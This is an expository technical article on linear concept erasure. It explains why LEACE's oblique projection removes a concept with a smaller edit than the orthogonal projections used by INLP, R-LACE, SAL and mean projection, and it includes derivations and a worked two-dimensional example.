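# Oblique and orthogonal projections in linear concept erasure

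## What linear concept erasure requires of a projection

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing a machine-learning model's internal vectors so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept, such as gender or part of speech, from them. A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or an X-ray image, into a list of numbers that its later stages use. This list is the representation X, and it has d coordinates, usually several hundred to several thousand. Each example also has a label Z for the concept. Z has two values unless stated otherwise, and p is the share of examples in one of the two classes. An eraser is a function that takes X and returns an edited vector of the same length, which replaces X without changing the network itself.

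Most linear erasers are projections, which map some directions to zero and leave others unchanged. Older methods, such as INLP, R-LACE and mean projection, use orthogonal projections, in which the removed directions are at right angles to the ones kept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), introduced in 2023, uses an oblique projection, in which the angle depends on the data. Both kinds can prevent linear classifiers from detecting a concept, but they differ in how they otherwise change the vectors.

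Erasure can be used to make a classifier fairer. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a classifier that screens CVs. Its input vectors carry markers of gender, which an employer may want to prevent the classifier from using. But some professions are strongly associated with gender, so careless erasure also damages the information about professions that the classifier needs. The same problem arises when erasure is used to protect privacy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study hospitals that share vectors computed from chest X-rays instead of the X-rays themselves. The vectors are meant for detecting a collapsed lung, but they also show whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment.

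The other use is scientific, to test whether a model relies on a concept. A simple classifier can sometimes predict a word's part of speech from layer 6 of a language model even if the model doesn't use part of speech at that layer. To find out whether it does, researchers erase the concept, let the rest of the network run on the edited vectors, and measure how far its output changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as amnesic probing. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies the same idea to single predictions. It defines the effect of a concept as the model's prediction from the original vector minus its prediction from the vector edited by LEACE.

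*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that amnesic probing assumes an eraser can remove the concept and nothing else. If the eraser also removes information about word frequency, and the model's predictions get worse, nobody can tell which loss was responsible. A fairness engineer may accept some loss of other information, but for a scientist it corrupts the measurement.

### Linear guardedness

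A linear predictor computes b + wᵀx, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The representation X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores X. (Plotted against the prediction, a convex loss never rises above the line segment joining two points on its curve. Squared error and logistic loss are both convex.) For example, if Z is 1 for 30% of examples and 0 for the rest, the best constant guess under squared error is 0.3, and if X linearly guards Z, no weighting of the coordinates improves on it.

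The condition is awkward to check in that form because it covers infinitely many predictors and losses. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that it is equivalent to each of two simpler conditions. The first is that the mean of X is the same in every class. For a binary label, this means that the mean difference δ, the mean of X in one class minus its mean in the other, is zero. The second is that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z, so the cross-covariance Σ_XZ is zero.

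The link between these two is a line of algebra. Code Z as 0 or 1, with p the share of ones. Then

Σ_XZ = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = p(E[X | Z=1] − E[X]) = p(1−p)δ.

Both classes contain examples, so p(1−p) is positive, and Σ_XZ is zero exactly when δ is zero. Coding Z as −1 and +1 doubles the covariance and changes nothing else.

That equal means imply guardedness follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear predictor η and look at the examples of one class. They share a label, so within the class the loss is a convex function of the prediction. Because η is linear, its average prediction over the class equals its prediction at the class mean. Replacing every example by its class mean can therefore only lower the expected loss, or leave it the same:

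E[L(η(X), Z)] ≥ E[L(η(E[X | Z]), Z)].

If the class means coincide, all the examples have collapsed onto a single point, so η gives the same answer for all of them. The right-hand side is then the loss of a constant guess, which means η did no better than a constant guess on the original examples.

The converse can be proved using logistic loss alone. The best constant predictor has w = 0 and assigns every input the probability p. The gradient of its expected loss with respect to w is E[(p − Z)X], which equals −Σ_XZ, or −p(1−p)δ. If δ is not zero, moving w slightly along δ lowers the loss, so some linear predictor does better than every constant one. Belrose and colleagues use the same first-order argument for any number of classes. Together, the two directions imply that if no logistic regression on a representation can do better than the best constant predictor, no linear predictor can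 do so under any other convex loss.

Because linear erasure depends only on Σ_XZ, the size of Σ_XZ can measure how much linear information is present. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) defines such a measure, which for a binary label is the squared length of Σ_XZ.

The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "no linear classifier" suggests, because it covers only convex losses and the error rate is not convex. For example, suppose a coordinate equals +1 for 90% of class A and −9 for the rest, with the signs reversed for class B. Both class means are zero, so the coordinate guards the label. Yet a rule that predicts A whenever the coordinate is positive is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression would never find this rule, because its best fit on such data is a constant. Similarly, He and colleagues point out that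 a linear score can still be informative under ranking measures when the class means are equal.

They also stress that the class means come from a sample, so an eraser makes them equal on the data used to fit it but only approximately equal on new data. Class means that are equal over a whole population can also differ within subgroups. In their X-ray data, LEACE left the chest tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that when the task and the sensitive attribute are associated, no eraser can achieve guardedness both overall and within each task group unless it removes all linear information about the task.

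Guarding against linear predictors also leaves nonlinear traces of the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier can readily recover the concept from these traces. Some methods from 2026 therefore run LEACE first and then try to remove what remains. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) found that a small neural network still scored, on average, about 19 percentage points away from chance after LEACE alone, and about 1.5 points away after LEACE followed by their method.

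### The kernel condition

The erasers compared here are affine maps, r(x) = Px + b, with a d-by-d matrix P and a constant vector b. Which of them produce a guarded representation? Covariance is linear and ignores constants, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

The edited vectors guard Z exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero, so the kernel of P must contain the columns of Σ_XZ. Holstege and colleagues call this the kernel constraint.

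For a binary label, Σ_XZ has one column, which points along δ, the direction that joins the two class means. An eraser must map this direction to zero but need not do so for any other. With k classes, coded by k indicator variables, Σ_XZ has k columns. The indicators always add up to 1, so the columns add up to zero and at most k−1 of them are linearly independent. Erasing a set of 18 part-of-speech tags therefore requires removing at most 17 dimensions.

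This condition is weak. Even the zero matrix satisfies it, although that matrix destroys all other information along with the concept. For a binary label, the condition imposes only d equations on the d² entries of a d-by-d matrix. With d = 768, that leaves 589,056 of the 589,824 degrees of freedom. Most of this freedom is useless because an eraser should not scramble directions unrelated to Z. Requiring P to be a projection with the smallest permitted kernel removes most of the freedom, but some remains because the kernel does not determine the subspace in which the outputs lie.

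### Kernel, range and the angle between them

A projection is a linear map P that satisfies P² = P, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Its range is the subspace of all its outputs, and it leaves every vector in that subspace unchanged. *Characterization of the oblique projector U(VU)†V with application to constrained least squares* (Černý, 2008) states that the range and the kernel share only the zero vector and together span the whole space. Every vector therefore splits in exactly one way into a part in the range, which the projection keeps, and a part in the kernel, which it removes.

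In two dimensions, a projection moves each point parallel to a fixed direction until it reaches a line through the origin. The direction is the kernel, and the line is the range. Two points that differ only along the kernel end up at the same place, so the projection erases the difference between them. The projection is orthogonal if the range is perpendicular to the kernel, and oblique otherwise. In concept erasure, the data determine the kernel, which has to run along δ, but the range can be any line through the origin that is not parallel to δ.

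For a kernel of one dimension, a single formula covers all the cases:

P = I − u vᵀ/(vᵀu), with vᵀu ≠ 0.

To apply it to a vector x, take the inner product vᵀx, divide by vᵀu, and subtract that many copies of u. Every point moves parallel to u, and v determines how far. Putting x = u gives u − u = 0, so the kernel is the line along u. Multiplying the output by vᵀ gives vᵀx − vᵀx = 0, so every output is at right angles to v, and the range consists of all vectors at right angles to v. The projection is orthogonal when v points along u and oblique otherwise. (The subtracted part, u vᵀ/(vᵀu), is itself a projection with kernel and range swapped, and is the simplest case of the formula in Černý's title.)

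For u = (1, 0) and the point (3, 2), setting v = (1, 0) makes the formula subtract 3u, which projects the point onto the vertical axis at (0, 2). Setting v = (1, 1) makes it subtract 5u, which projects the point onto the line y = −x at (−2, 2). Both projections have the horizontal axis as their kernel, so both would erase the concept completely if the mean difference were horizontal.

For a binary label, guardedness determines u but not v. Rescaling v doesn't change P, so the choice of v has d−1 free parameters. In the plane, the only free parameter is the tilt of the screen.

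### Covariance, whitening and edit size

Choosing v sensibly requires some knowledge of how the data spread, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs. Σ also gives the variance along any other direction, since vᵀX has variance vᵀΣv. In the plane, the data can be pictured as an elliptical cloud. Correlation between the coordinates tilts the ellipse, and unequal variances along its axes elongate it.

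Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that turns the ellipse into a circle, so that the data have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. A matrix W does this if WΣWᵀ = I. Infinitely many matrices qualify, because rotating a circle leaves it unchanged. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that the symmetric choice, W = Σ^(−1/2), keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the original in mean squared distance. LEACE uses this choice. Unwhitening applies the inverse of W to return to the original coordinates.

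Whitening changes angles, so a projection that is orthogonal in one set of coordinates is usually oblique in the other. Suppose the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. Whitening then halves the first coordinate. The orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (½, 1) and (½, −1), whose inner product is −¾. In general, two directions a and c are orthogonal after whitening when aᵀΣ⁻¹c = 0. This condition is the same for every whitening matrix, because whitening matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves angles.

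To compare erasers that all satisfy the kernel condition, Belrose and colleagues measure the edit size, the mean squared distance between the original and the edited vector, E‖r(X) − X‖². The constant b, which had no bearing on guardedness, does matter here. They show that the best b is E[X] − P E[X], which leaves the overall mean of the data where it was. With that b, a rank-one projection moves each point by u times vᵀ(x − E[X])/(vᵀu), and averaging the squared length gives

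edit size = ‖u‖² · vᵀΣv/(vᵀu)².

Only v can be chosen in this expression. An eraser makes a large edit when the data vary a lot along v, or when v is nearly orthogonal to u, which makes the denominator close to zero. In the second case, the screen is almost parallel to the rays, so points have to move a long way to reach it.

Belrose and colleagues treat a small edit as a proxy for the actual goal, which is to preserve the other information in X. Holstege and colleagues instead first use part of the freedom in choosing the range to preserve the covariance between X and a task label exactly, then make the edit as small as they can.

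### A running example

An example from the appendix of the LEACE paper is small enough to work through by hand. The representation has two coordinates. The first, X1, and the label Z are independent, and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The second coordinate is their sum, X2 = X1 + Z. That gives four equally likely points:

| X1 | X2 | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | +1 |
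| −1 | −2 | −1 |

Both coordinates have mean zero. X1 has variance 1, X2 has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The label has covariance 0 with X1 and 1 with X2, so Σ_XZ = (0, 1). The class means are (0, 1) for Z = +1 and (0, −1) for Z = −1, so their difference, δ = (0, 2), has the same direction as Σ_XZ.

Before erasure, a linear predictor recovers Z without error because Z = X2 − X1. It needs both coordinates, even though X1 alone carries no information about Z. X1 does carry information about X2, which will matter in deciding what to keep.

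The kernel condition says that P must send (0, 1) to zero, so its second column has to be zero. Apart from the zero matrix, the only projections of this kind are

P = [[1, 0], [c, 0]],

which send a point (x1, x2) to (x1, c·x1). The light runs straight up and down the page, and the screen is a line through the origin with slope c. The edited vector depends on X1 alone, and X1 is independent of Z, so here every value of c hides the label from nonlinear predictors as well as linear ones.

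## The directions that INLP, R-LACE and mean projection remove

An orthogonal projection leaves much less to choose than an oblique one. In the formula P = I − u vᵀ/(vᵀu), orthogonality forces v to point along u, so the kernel settles the whole projection. For a binary label, guardedness requires a kernel that contains δ. Exactly one orthogonal projection of rank d−1 therefore guards the label:

P = I − δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

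Mean projection removes δ, the difference between the two class means. Computing δ takes two averages and a subtraction, yet the method appeared only in 2022. Earlier methods looked for the direction by training classifiers. The best known of them, INLP, removes a direction other than δ, so it has to repeat the training and removal, often dozens of times.

### INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection. It starts from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to find out what a representation contains. A linear probe depends on a vector x only through the inner product wᵀx with its weight vector w. Removing the component of every vector along w therefore makes that probe useless. For a binary label, the algorithm runs as follows:

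1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the current vectors, and take its weight vector w.
2. Replace every vector x by x − w(wᵀx)/‖w‖². This is the orthogonal projection onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors at right angles to w.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing the majority class.

With more than two classes, a probe has several weight vectors, and each round removes their span.

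The product of INLP's projections is itself an orthogonal projection, which isn't true of products of projections in general. A probe that starts at zero and learns by gradient steps on a convex loss has a weight vector w that is a weighted sum of its training vectors. In the second round, those vectors are all orthogonal to the first w, so the second w is too. The same argument applies to later rounds, so the product after n rounds is the orthogonal projection that removes all n probe directions.

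Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They took the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. Their probes were support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that separate classes by the widest possible gap. The SVM distinguished male from female words perfectly at first, and its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. They ran 300 rounds on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates.

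Two classes have one mean difference, and by the kernel condition, removing it is enough to erase the concept. This contradicts the explanation that INLP takes many rounds because many directions each capture part of gender, giving the gender subspace dozens to hundreds of dimensions. INLP takes many rounds because of the direction that each probe picks.

### Why a probe picks the wrong direction

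For a least-squares probe, setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives Σw = Σ_XZ, so w points along Σ⁻¹δ. The kernel condition, however, requires removing δ itself.

The factor Σ⁻¹ appears because good prediction depends on noise as well as on class differences. A coordinate that differs a lot between the classes may get little weight because it also varies a lot for other reasons, while one that doesn't differ at all may get a large weight because it helps cancel noise in other coordinates. In the running example, δ = (0, 2), but w = (−1, 1), because Z = X2 − X1.

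After one round of INLP, the mean difference is

Pδ = δ − w(wᵀδ)/‖w‖².

This is zero only if δ and w are parallel, which happens exactly when Σδ is a multiple of δ, that is, when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. Otherwise the class means still differ, and some linear predictor can still beat a constant guess. (In whitened data Σ is the identity, every direction is an eigenvector, and one round would do.)

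The remaining mean difference has length ‖δ‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ, and this can be most of the original length. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 100 and 1, and δ = (10, 1), then w points along (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees from δ, and one round leaves 98% of the length of the mean difference.

In the running example, the first round projects onto the line x2 = x1:

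| Original point | After one round of INLP | After mean projection | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | +1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | +1 |
| (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | −1 |

Both coordinates now equal X1 + Z/2. This has covariance ½ with Z and variance 5/4, so its correlation with Z is 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45. A linear predictor can still cut the squared error by a fifth, and a threshold at 1 classifies three of the four points correctly. INLP therefore runs a second round. Only the direction (1, 1) remains, so the new probe has to point along it, and projecting it out sends every point to zero. This removes X1 along with Z, whereas mean projection keeps X1 and sets X2 to zero.

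That outcome is not peculiar to two dimensions. A short calculation gives the number of rounds when every probe is an exact least-squares fit. Let V be the span of the directions removed so far. The next probe w′ is a least-squares fit within the space at right angles to V, so, up to scaling, Σw′ − δ lies in V. Hence w′ equals Σ⁻¹δ plus Σ⁻¹ times some vector in V. Since the first direction is Σ⁻¹δ, the directions removed after n rounds have the same span as

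Σ⁻¹δ, Σ⁻²δ, …, Σ⁻ⁿδ.

Linear classifiers can no longer predict the label from the representation once this span contains δ. If δ has components in m eigenspaces of Σ, this first happens at round m. In data without special structure, the d eigenvalues all differ and δ has some component along every eigenvector, so m = d. Exact least-squares INLP then has to reduce the representation to zero to erase the label.

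Practitioners stop INLP earlier, when a new probe's accuracy is close to chance, usually while a faint difference between the means remains. They also regularize the probes, which changes the direction removed. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error, gives w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σ_XZ. When λ is much larger than the variances in Σ, the matrix in brackets is almost a multiple of the identity, and w points almost along δ. In the running example, the ridge probe points along (−1, 1 + λ), which is 45 degrees from δ when λ = 0 and less than 6 degrees when λ = 9. Strongly penalized logistic regression behaves the same way, because its weights stay close to zero, where the gradient of the loss points along δ. A heavily penalized probe therefore gives a better direction to remove, even though it predicts the label less well.

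The distinction between w and δ also explains why gender labels in the GloVe experiment could still be predicted after the direction that defined them was removed. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their projection onto the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They removed this direction together with nine other difference vectors between gendered words, such as "woman" and "man", and a linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP reduced this to 54.4%. They concluded that gender is encoded in many subtle ways that people would not think of. But suppose the word vectors x had a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and call the he–she direction a. If labels were assigned by the value of aᵀx, the class means would differ along Σa, and the best linear probe would be a itself. In that case w is a, and removing it leaves δ largely in place if the two directions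 are far apart.

### Mean projection and SAL

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection as a replacement for INLP because of a different weakness of the probe. When the classes are separable, the weight vector of an SVM depends only on the points of each class nearest the gap between them. Projecting along this vector rules out a perfect linear classifier, but if most points lie well away from the gap, an imperfect one can still be very accurate. A class mean depends on every point in the class, so they project along the difference between the class means instead. For n classes, they remove n−1 such differences.

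They measured success by the number of points that the best linear classifier gets wrong. By this measure, the mean is vulnerable to outliers, because a few of them can pull it away from the bulk of its class. Their second method instead uses the Tukey median, a point chosen so that every hyperplane through it has many points on both sides. They proved that projecting along the difference between the two classes' Tukey medians forces as many errors as any projection can guarantee in the worst case, up to a constant factor. In d dimensions, that guarantee is only about one in d+1 of the points in the smaller class, so for some data no single projection can bring accuracy near chance. Mean projection nevertheless always achieves guardedness as defined by convex losses. Finding the Tukey median takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions, and they ran their experiments with means only.

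Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, derived nearly the same projection from covariance. Their method, SAL (spectral attribute removal), uses the singular value decomposition of Σ_XZ. This finds the unit directions in the representation space and the label space along which projections have the largest covariance, then the next such pair orthogonal to the first, and so on. The directions in the representation space are the left singular vectors, and SAL removes the top k of them by an orthogonal projection.

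Belrose and colleagues pointed out in *LEACE* that SAL guarantees guardedness if k equals the rank of Σ_XZ, because the removed vectors then span all its columns. For a binary label, SAL with k = 1 is therefore mean projection. With more classes, a k below the rank leaves the weaker covariances in place. Shao and colleagues suggest choosing k by a threshold on the ratio between the largest singular value and the first one that is kept, but this does not ensure guardedness.

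Their own results look inconsistent with this. On GloVe, removing one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy on gender at 100%, and removing two brought it to 50.2%. A lack of centring probably explains this. The derivation assumes that X and Z have mean zero, but the experiments coded gender as two indicator variables. If the vectors are not centred, the columns of the matrix are proportional to the two class means instead of to their difference, δ. When the classes are balanced and their means are long compared with the distance between them, the top singular vector points roughly along the overall mean, which is irrelevant to gender, and the second points roughly along δ.

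SAL was also much faster than INLP because it has no probes to train. On GloVe, SAL took 0.03 seconds and INLP took 50 seconds. On a set of tweets, SAL took 0.37 seconds and INLP took 100 minutes.

### R-LACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, kept the trained predictor but changed what the projection responds to. INLP finds the best predictor and removes its direction, without asking what another predictor could do afterwards. They instead set up a game between two players:

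min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here ℓ is a loss function, and the sum is over the examples. One player chooses the weights θ to minimize the loss, while the other chooses P, an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions, to maximize it. With a good P, the loss stays high for every θ.

For squared error they solved the game exactly. Their Proposition 3.1 states that the optimal P removes the single direction Xᵀy, where X is the matrix with one centred example per row and y is the vector of centred labels. This is the sample covariance between representation and label, so it points along δ. Once P has removed Xᵀy, the projected data have no covariance with y, so the best θ predicts the mean and leaves an error equal to the variance of y. No other P can force a larger error, because θ = 0 always achieves this one.

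In Proposition 4.1, the first direction that INLP removes is the least-squares solution (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the sample version of w. This generally differs from Xᵀy, the sample version of δ, so INLP does not find the smallest set of directions to remove.

INLP falls short because of how it trains the probe, not because it repeats the projection. Proposition 4.2 states that INLP is optimal if the probe maximizes covariance with the label, as in the older technique of partial least squares, instead of minimizing prediction error. For a binary label, the direction of greatest covariance is δ, and INLP would finish in one round. The 2020 paper discussed partial least squares and described it as less suited to classification. That is true for predicting the label, but the covariance direction is the right one to remove when erasing it.

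For logistic loss, Ravfogel and colleagues found no closed form and turned to numerical optimization. This is difficult because the average of two orthogonal projections is usually not a projection, so the set of projections is not convex. They relaxed the problem, hence the R in R-LACE, by replacing the set with its convex hull, the Fantope. The Fantope consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the rank of the projection. A matrix in the Fantope can shrink a direction partway instead of keeping or deleting it.

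The algorithm alternates between some gradient steps on θ that lower the loss and some on P that raise it. After each change to P, it returns P to the Fantope by subtracting the same number from all the eigenvalues and clipping them to between 0 and 1, choosing the number so that the results sum to d−k. At the end it keeps the d−k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which turns P into an orthogonal projection. Nothing guarantees that the alternation converges, and the loss did not settle smoothly in the experiments in "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure". The paper handles this by freezing P at intervals, training a fresh predictor against it, and stopping when that predictor does no better than always guessing the majority class.

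A year later, Belrose and colleagues proved that guardedness is equivalent to equal class means, which gives the missing closed form. The second player does best when no predictor beats a constant guess, and under logistic loss that requires Pδ = 0. If P removes one dimension, it must therefore be mean projection. The relaxed problem has the same solution, because a matrix in the Fantope with Pδ = 0 has one eigenvalue equal to zero, and the other d−1 must add up to d−1 without any exceeding 1, so they all equal 1. An exact rank-one solution of R-LACE for a binary label is therefore mean projection, which can be computed directly from the difference of the two class means with less computation than the gradient steps that approximate it.

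The experiments fit this account. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the BERT vectors of the biographies to 300 dimensions, erased gender, and then trained classifiers for gender and for profession:

| Vectors | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 1 dimension removed | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions removed | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension removed | 52.5 | 78.9 |
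| R-LACE, 100 dimensions removed | 52.8 | 77.3 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. One round of INLP made almost no difference, as expected if w and δ were far apart, whereas removing one dimension was enough for R-LACE. These results contradicted the earlier view that gender occupies dozens of directions.

### One projection against thirty-five

In 2022, Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated INLP's original experiments with mean projection. On GloVe, one projection reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to get as low. With neutral words as a third class, projecting out two mean differences reduced accuracy to about 34%, which INLP approached after 12 rounds.

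They then compared side effects, running INLP for the full 35 rounds of the original study. They listed the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words before and after erasure. Mean projection changed 8 of these 120 neighbours, and INLP changed 43.

Two results seemed to favour INLP. It raised the correlation between the word vectors and human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, whereas mean projection raised it only to 0.385. INLP also did better on two of three tests for stereotyped associations, such as those between male names and careers. Perhaps its additional rounds removed traces of gender that a single projection missed.

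Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions and repeated this 500 times. Agreement with human ratings rose to 0.478 on average, and INLP's 0.489 fell within the 95% interval. Random projections alone reached 0.447. The association scores showed a similar pattern, except that random projections improved them only after a targeted projection. INLP's apparent advantage therefore came mostly from reducing the number of dimensions. A small neural network also recovered gender slightly less well after mean projection (81.6%) than after INLP (85.0%), so INLP does not seem to have removed more gender information.

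The evidence on fairness was more mixed. The measure for the biographies was the gap between genders in how often a classifier recognized a profession correctly. Mean projection reduced this gap more than INLP when the text was represented by word counts, but INLP reduced it more with BERT.

### Damage to features that are not the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, made a separate criticism about what a probe learns. They assumed a setting as favourable to INLP as possible, in which the representation consists of two separate blocks of coordinates, one caused by the concept and one relevant to the main task. The concept block alone predicts the concept perfectly, so the probe does not need the other block.

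They proved that a probe trained to maximize its margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest points, may use the task block anyway. The best probe that uses only the concept block has a few points nearest to its boundary. If the task features happen to separate those points by concept, tilting the probe slightly towards the task features widens the margin. Both probes classify every point correctly, but training selects the tilted one because its margin is wider.

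Projecting out a tilted direction mixes the two blocks. Let m be a task feature, such as evidence about a person's profession, and let c be a gender feature. Suppose the probe points along (½, 1) instead of (0, 1). The projection then replaces m with 0.8m − 0.4c, so a profession classifier that read only m now receives an input that depends on gender. For someone with m = 1 and c = 3, that input changes from 1 to −0.4, and the predicted profession flips. Later rounds cannot undo the mixing. Kumar and colleagues proved that enough rounds can reduce the whole representation to zero.

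They tested this on classifiers they had trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept. These classifiers had no reason to use the concept, so erasing it should have made no difference. They varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% of examples (no correlation) upwards. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and fell faster when the correlation was higher. On a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was the presence of negation, accuracy fell to chance at every level except no correlation.

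Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task with 80% agreement, changing the sentence length already shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy began to drop. INLP had made the classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored. Amnesic probing with INLP would also have wrongly suggested that the original classifier relied on that concept.

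Shao and colleagues saw a similar effect of correlation in tweets labelled for sentiment and for the author's dialect. INLP did not reduce sentiment accuracy when the two labels were independent, but when they agreed in 80% of cases, it cut accuracy from 72% to 52%, close to chance. SAL, which removed two directions, kept accuracy at 72% in the correlated case.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. Mean projection trains no probe, but part of their argument still applies to it. If task and concept are correlated, the task features have different means in the two concept classes, so δ has a component along them, and removing δ mixes the blocks too. Any eraser that guards the concept has to alter those features, because they predict the concept by themselves. Kumar and colleagues want an eraser to remove what the concept causes and leave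 everything correlated with it alone, which is incompatible with guardedness in such data. Mean projection does avoid unnecessary damage. If the task features have the same mean in both classes, δ has no component along them and removing it leaves them unchanged, whereas a probe's direction may still have a component along them. Mean projection also removes only one dimension.

### The case for orthogonality

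INLP, R-LACE, SAL and mean projection remove different directions, but all of them use orthogonal projections. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the original reason in 2020. An orthogonal projection sends each vector to the nearest point of the subspace it projects onto, so they argued that it disturbs distances least among all projections onto the nullspace of a given probe. They also proved that projecting out a unit vector w shrinks the distance between x and x′ by at most |wᵀx − wᵀx′|, so two words with the same gender component stay exactly as far apart as they were. The papers on R-LACE and SAL likewise justify their projections as the smallest change to the input.

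The geometry is correct, and an orthogonal projection also never increases the distance between two points, whereas an oblique one can. But the nearest-point argument assumes that the subspace is already fixed. In INLP, it is fixed as the probe's nullspace. Guardedness instead requires the points to move along δ, as Belrose and colleagues stress in *LEACE*, but the best subspace to project them onto need not be the one orthogonal to δ.

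In the running example, the first round of INLP moves every point to the nearest point on the line x2 = x1, and Z stays readable. An oblique projection that moves the points vertically to the same line hides Z completely. It takes (1, 2) and (1, 0) to (1, 1), and (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) to (−1, −1). Every point moves by 1, so the mean squared distance is 1. Mean projection also hides Z completely, but it moves two of the points by 2 and leaves the other two where they are, so the mean squared distance is 2.

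## How LEACE uses whitening, and why its projection is oblique

With four points in a plane, a little trial and error is enough to find an oblique projection that makes a smaller edit than mean projection. LEACE computes the best such projection for any data, with any number of dimensions and classes, using only the mean of X, the covariance matrix Σ and the cross-covariance Σ_XZ.

### The smallest edit that erases the label

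Among all affine maps r(x) = Px + b, LEACE is the solution to

minimize E‖PX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(PX + b, Z) = 0.

The quantity to minimize is the edit size, and the constraint is the kernel condition PΣ_XZ = 0. The problem does not require P to be a projection of either kind. Belrose and colleagues proved that the solution is nevertheless always a projection:

P = I − W⁺ΠW, b = E[X] − P E[X].

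Here W is the symmetric whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣ_XZ. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. If the data vary in every direction, it is the ordinary inverse, Σ^(1/2). If they don't, Σ has no inverse, and the pseudoinverse inverts W on the directions that do vary and sends the others to zero. Putting P and b together gives

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − E[X]).

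Let c be the average displacement, E[PX + b − X]. Each point's displacement is c plus a part that averages to zero, so the edit size is ‖c‖² plus the mean squared length of that part. Only c depends on b, and the b above minimizes the edit size by making c zero. The constraint doesn't involve b, so the rest of the derivation can assume that X has mean zero.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

The formula for r(x) describes three operations, starting from the right:

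1. Subtract the mean from x and multiply by W, which whitens the result.
2. Multiply by Π, which extracts the component that covaries with the label. For a binary label, this is the component along the line joining the two whitened class means.
3. Multiply by W⁺ to return that component to the original coordinates, and subtract it from x.

In the running example, Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] and the whitening matrix is W = [[3, −1], [−1, 2]]/√5. The table shows the whitened coordinates multiplied by √5 so that they are whole numbers.

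| Original point | Whitened (×√5) | Whitened and projected (×√5) | Unwhitened | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | +1 |
| (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | +1 |
| (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | −1 |

Whitening turns the parallelogram of points into a square, with the two classes on opposite sides. The projection slides these sides together along the line joining their midpoints, so each point coincides with a point of the other class. Unwhitening then puts the merged points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The matrix P = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] combines all three steps into a vertical projection onto the line x2 = x1.

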